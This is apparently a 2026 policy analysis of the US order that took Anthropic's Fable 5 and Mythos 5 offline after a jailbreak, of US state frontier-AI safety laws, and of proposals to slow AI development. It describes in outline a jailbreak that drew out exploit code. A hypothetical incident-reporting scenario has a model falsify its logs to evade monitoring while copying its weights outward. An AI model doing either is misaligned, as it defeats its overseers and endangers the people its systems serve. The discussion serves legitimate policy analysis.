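Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Several technology companies spoke to the White House about security, but a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had the most influence, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New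 York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations said Anthropic had been happy to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to talk but would not withdraw a commercial product before seeing the evidence.

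### How an export rule closed a website

The department normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

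Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter at length, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

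The letter covered people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the law can treat that as an export to Canada. Some news reports said the order also covered green card holders, but the export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. They do count people on temporary work visas, including some of Anthropic's employees. Rozenshtein points out that the order could have locked out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

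Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have stopped foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic could be sure of complying only by shutting out everyone.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation on the risk that a technology will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, says the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a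 factual basis. But it calls the use of this regulation against every foreign person in the world unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model through a website or API counts as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power.

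The department could defend its position in at least two ways:

- It could argue that access amounts to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.
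- It could argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

The second defence is the more promising, but it depends on how serious the flaw in the safeguards was.

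### How serious the flaw was

The government feared that people would use the flaw to access Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing the safeguards or otherwise changing its model.

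Anthropic called the flaw narrow. Its testers found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code for the single exploit. If these results are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated abilities from Chinese or Russian intelligence, which could get them from other models.

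Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others supported it. Several officials told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The Commerce Department's own review before the launch had found no significant concerns. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

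The comparison with other models shows how little Amazon's researchers had extracted, but officials may reasonably have worried on the first afternoon about what a skilled attacker could get with the same method. Anthropic later reported that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot compare the two assessments.

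### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, and he lifted the rest of the controls four days later.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
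| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved organisations in the US, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | The approved US organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government kept some influence even without a licence requirement, because Anthropic continued to coordinate with it over who should get Mythos 5 (last row of the table).

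The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards that had prompted the order.

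Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for releasing future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

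A dispute about one flaw in one model therefore ended with conditions on models Anthropic had not yet released. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The June order had said the government would not require approval.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

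OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

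OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies. It wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI calls the arrangement a short-term step toward a broad release and argues that it should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

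CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them, according to Fortune (2026). The review therefore did not show other developers what the government would want from their own models.

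Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July, citing a source, that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was legally right about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had received no order. But OpenAI accepted the request while its main competitor's public model was offline under threat of criminal penalties, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

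### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, which limited the damage. Forrester, a market research company, judges in *Total Recall* that most businesses had not yet built the model into their products and were unlikely to suffer substantial harm. A suspension six months after release could have been much more disruptive.

Legion, an American legal technology startup with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming that every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. Anthropic offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded their subscriptions around the time of the launch, according to a Forbes report cited by Tech Jacks Solutions. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost. The order came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to go public at a valuation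 above $900 billion.

Cyber defenders, whom the June order was supposed to help, lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the approved list lost it for longer. Foreign governments also saw how easily Washington could cut off a service they might come to depend on. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

### Emergency discretion or a statutory process

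The argument for broad emergency powers is that a cyberattack can do permanent damage, while a company can switch a suspended model back on. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the view that officials who fear a jailbreak should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Publishing a detailed account of the problem could also help attackers. Writing a new regulation takes months, and by then a dangerous model might have reached millions of users.

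Anthropic was able to disable both models within hours of the order because every user depended on servers it controlled. The R Street Institute argues in its analysis of the episode that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, but the company could not use them to block users by nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The same order could not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

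In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A few days earlier, Amodei had argued for such a power, with independent risk assessment and protection against political favouritism. Favouritism was a concern in this case because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

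In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. If Congress set rules on these points in advance, developers would know what to avoid and courts could check the department's decisions against those rules.

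Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence, does not need sign-off from other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports him saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June order.

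The order is a flawed deterrent because Anthropic received it despite having let the government test Fable 5 before release. A threat encourages cooperation only if companies believe that cooperating will protect them. The department has published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts, so a developer cannot know whether its next model will prompt a similar order. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first point. A company should not write the scale for judging its own product, but CAISI could adopt a similar one.

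Congress could let the department act quickly and still protect due process. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, the department could still have stopped Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to justify a longer suspension to someone independent or let the model return.

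The courts have not settled whether the department had the authority to issue the order. Legion's lawsuit did not resolve the question because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next company to receive such a letter will have hours to decide whether to obey an order that may be unlawful, and it will probably comply because of the threat of criminal penalties.

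## State laws in the United States and the attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have the only binding rules in the United States written specifically for frontier developers. Their laws set out in advance what developers must do, which the Commerce Department had not done before its order took Fable 5 offline. President Trump opposes such laws, and his administration has spent a year looking for ways to override them.

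### Which developers and risks the laws cover

California's SB 53 came first and became the template for the others. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

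Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to weaken it under pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million.

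Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions in all three laws.

The laws deal with "catastrophic risk". In California and New York this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

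- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition does not cover political content, which makes up much of China's filing test, or information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

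### What large developers must do

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Another of the ten is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply to unreleased models, which China's 2023 measures exempt.

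Neither California nor New York sets the level of safety that a framework must achieve. A company could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply. It could also weaken its framework later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But breaking a framework while it is in force violates state law, so a framework is much stronger than a voluntary promise such as the September accord.

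A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers only need to include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The table shows the main differences apart from incident reporting.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
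|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower terms | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous channel | None in the act | Protection for employees and confidential channels |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

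In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. California and New York apply them only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a serious incident but faces no civil penalty under either law for failing to do so.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets an unusual entry requirement. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts for regulators, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of this size. Unlike a Chinese filing, the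 New York filing does not require a model to pass a test.

California's whistleblower terms protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. If an employee sues and shows that the company punished them partly because of the report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

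SB 53 offers less protection to engineers outside the safety team, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them when they report legal violations. Safety staff in New York would have to rely entirely on general employment law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that SB 315 protects employees who raise AI safety concerns.

### Outside audits

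Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement, which has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. The audits in the September accord share this problem, but unlike those audits, Illinois's are mandatory for large developers.

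California has instead started to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026:

- SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for expertise and independence. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
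- AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit that the law covers without registering. The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry, and the public can report misconduct.

SB 813 encourages developers to hire a verifier but does not require it. A developer sued over harm could present an audit as evidence, although the audit would not settle the case. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

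Illinois's audit duty starts on the same day as California's deadline for its criteria, and a year before the deadline for California's registry. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore have to decide for themselves what a competent audit involves. The California agency could learn from those early audits when it revises its criteria, which SB 813 requires it to do regularly.

### One incident in three states

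Suppose a developer above both thresholds operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its engineers discover that a model working on the company's own software has falsified its activity logs to prevent the monitoring system from detecting that it was copying its weights to an outside server. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and the company concludes that the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

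This is a "critical safety incident" in California and New York even though nobody has been hurt. The example assumes that Illinois uses the same definition and counts from the moment of discovery. The company then has these deadlines:

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March |
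| Illinois | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: Tuesday 21 March |

In New York, the 72-hour reporting period can start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it should not wait for its investigation to finish. The first report can be short, and the company can amend it as it learns more. New York and California ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

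Now suppose the copied model has entered a hospital's network and could shut down equipment that keeps patients alive. California and New York then require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Illinois has the same limit, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

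The public might never learn which company was involved. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If the company reported to nobody and this was its first violation in each state, it would risk penalties of up to $3 million in total. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest laboratories.

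A less deceptive model could cause serious trouble without its developer having to report it. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm is reportable only if it results from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. Under these definitions, it would probably be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California and New York exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but that exclusion might not cover a test of hacking skill.

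### From the December order to the November task force

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, could not cancel a state law by itself, because preemption normally requires a statute from Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under one. Trump instead used the order to pressure the states. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue them, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

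New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the litigation task force on 9 January 2026, and in March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI. The framework would have stopped states from regulating AI development, and the three frontier laws regulate development from the start of training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described the New York and California laws as possible prime targets of the administration's campaign.

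The Justice Department would have difficulty in court with two arguments suggested in the December order. The first is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers in other states. The second is that state laws conflict with existing federal rules, which is hard to show without a federal statute on frontier models.

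The department did intervene in one lawsuit over a different kind of state law. In April 2026 it backed xAI's challenge to a Colorado statute on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislature replaced the statute in May, before the court ruled on its validity, so the case left open whether a state can require safety frameworks and incident reports. In November, Tam's legal overview still listed the duties in all three frontier laws, which suggests that no court had blocked them.

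The task force has since become part of a larger one, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department created in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review (2026) reports that it will incorporate the earlier group's work and coordinate the civil lawsuits that the department brings over AI. It will also coordinate criminal cases, advise on legislation and work with the president's Super Intelligence Force. The memorandum puts much more emphasis on fraud and on misuse by foreign governments than on disputes with US states. The department can still sue a state, but its lawyers now have to divide their attention between those lawsuits and many other tasks.

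So far the administration has had more success with political pressure. The Utah bill died after the White House opposed it, but Utah's Republican legislature had reason to listen. Illinois passed SB 315 with broad bipartisan support, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to the Daily Herald. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports.

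### Congress after the elections

Congress could settle the question by statute, and its members have proposed very different bills. A House bill from September 2025, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would have suspended many state AI laws for five years. In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as California. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce her reworked bill.

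The November elections made it much less likely that Congress will override state laws without replacing them. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports an early count that gave Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats. Republicans keep their majorities until January and could still try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, as they did in 2025. But in July of that year the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium with no federal rules to replace state laws, even though Republicans controlled the chamber.

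The new majorities are too small to pass a strict federal law alone. Two Senate races and 25 House races were still open in that count. Even if Democrats won all of them, they would have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and 277 representatives, 13 short of the two-thirds needed in the House to override a veto. A federal law would therefore need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

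Republicans and many technology companies want a single national rule, while Democrats want one with substantive requirements. A federal bill that adopted the states' requirements and overrode the state laws could give each side part of what it wants. MultiState reports that OpenAI has described the state laws as the start of such a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". The hardest question would be whether states could still add stricter rules when models improved or would have to wait for Congress.

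### Patchwork or common standard

Apart from the fear of losing to China, the main argument for preemption is that companies should not have to obey 50 different sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Under these laws, the developer in the example above has to write to three sets of officials on two timetables, file an ownership statement in New York and pay for an audit in Illinois. The laws could diverge further even if no other state passed one, because New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, including the compute threshold.

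Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) largely agrees. A company can mostly comply by writing one framework and following the strictest deadline everywhere, since a report that arrives within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The laws would conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited, and nothing in the California and New York texts does that. California also bars its cities and counties from adding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

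The argument that state laws burden small firms is weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A startup that trains a model with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law. One that exceeds the threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A startup that only fine-tunes someone else's large open-weight model is probably exempt too, because the definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The argument is stronger against broader state laws that cover ordinary businesses using AI, for example in hiring.

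Congress could remove much of the duplication without overriding state laws. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least equivalent. The federal standard can be a guidance document rather than a statute. A developer that chose this option would follow the federal standard and send New York a copy of each report, and failing to meet the standard would still violate state law. A statute that overrode the state laws without replacing them would also remove the duplication, but it would end the duties to publish a framework, report incidents and submit to audits.

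## The proposal to slow the frontier and the US–China dialogue

Opponents of strict American rules often argue that the United States could lose to China, and that fear also shapes the best-known proposal to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, which he calls "pacing". Two weeks later the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

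### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI models have begun helping to build their successors, and he believes this has made progress much faster since the summer. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

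Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models do show these problems, so researchers could make good use of extra time. Companies would still train new models under his plan, but they would take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

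- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break the law.
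- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other is doing.

The proposal puts evaluators first because a company will not slow down for long if it suspects its competitors are cheating. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk team. An outside auditor who visits once a year could miss a training run that began and ended between visits.

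Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he doubts that the industry can police itself and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while warning about commercial pressure. An evaluator with no legal powers can still discover a problem, but the company that invited the evaluator can also withdraw the invitation. California's SB 53 could supply part of the missing penalty, since it obliges large developers to follow a safety framework and an evaluator would be well placed to notice a violation.

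OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and proposed that Congress include them in a federal law. The law would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the plan but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by staying at the front.

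### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's limit on pacing is a simple one. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. Suppose the lead is eight months, meaning that the best Chinese models match the American ones of eight months ago. This is within the range of six to nine months that David Sacks has given, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode that itself puts the lead at six and a half. Progress can then be counted in months at the normal American rate:

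lead afterwards = lead at the start − (Chinese pace − American pace) × length of the slowdown

A pace of 1 is normal progress and a pace of 0 is a complete stop. If American companies stop for six months while China continues normally, the lead falls to 8 − (1 − 0) × 6 = 2 months. If they stop for twelve months, China catches up after eight and finishes four months ahead. Other assumptions give very different results:

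| American pace | Chinese pace | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | US ahead by 2 months | China ahead by 4 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | US ahead by 5 months | US ahead by 2 months |
| 0 | 1.5 | China ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | US ahead by 5 months | US ahead by 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | US ahead by 8 months | US ahead by 8 months |

The Chinese pace is the hardest number to predict. Chinese laboratories catch up partly by learning from American models and adopting methods that American laboratories have already tested. During a pause they would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down as they approached the American level. They also have much less computing power, about a sixteenth of the American total by 80,000 Hours' estimate. But they could speed up if they obtained more chips or automated more of their own research.

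The calculation also treats every month of progress as equal. If AI is speeding up its own development, the latest eight months may contain far more progress than the eight before them. The calculation also leaves out what happens after the pause, when American companies could advance faster than before by using data centres built in the meantime.

Even so, an eight-month lead is too short to allow even one extra year for safety work unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But if China keeps its normal pace, American companies would lose a month of lead for every extra month, whether they stopped or only slowed down. At half speed, for example, they would need 24 months to make twelve months' progress, so they would gain twelve months for safety work and lose twelve months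 of lead.

### Chips and distillation

Amodei therefore combines pacing with measures to hold China back. He wants the United States to stop selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the theft of model weights. He also wants it to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's second essay backs three export-control bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

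He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model without permission. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But a competitor that distils a model without permission can gain some of that model's abilities with far less computing power than the developer needed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service prohibit this.

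In July Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot close the gap, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He also argued for chip controls on the grounds that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right on both points, China would find it hard to pull ahead during a long pause while those controls are in force, so the limit on pacing would be looser than his September essay suggests.

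The two governments disagree about whether Chinese companies are improperly distilling American models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Beijing rejected the accusations and promised to retaliate against any penalties. In September Anthropic made a different claim, that Moonshot had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passed off the answers as its own.

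To settle the dispute, the governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to collect evidence, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out. The best evidence is probably in American companies' usage logs and Chinese companies' training data, which neither side has much reason to show the other. Both governments do have a reason to close the overseas proxy services through which Chinese merchants sell access to Claude. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese regulators are worried about the data these services send abroad, and closing them would also remove one way to collect Claude's answers for distillation.

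### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and dismissed warnings about human extinction as "a hoax". He agrees with Amodei about keeping China behind but has been more willing to sell it chips. His administration blocks exports of Nvidia's newest processors but allows limited sales of the older H200 with a 25% surcharge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths. American data centres also depend on Chinese components.

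China's Foreign Ministry spokesman responded on 14 September, warning that "threat narratives", hostility and cutthroat rivalry would damage international efforts to govern AI. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to how Amodei had framed the issue, not taking a position on any particular way of slowing down.

The state media outlet Global Times went further, objecting to the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also reports the charge that the essay followed a "Cold War playbook", a phrase he attributes to Xi Jinping.

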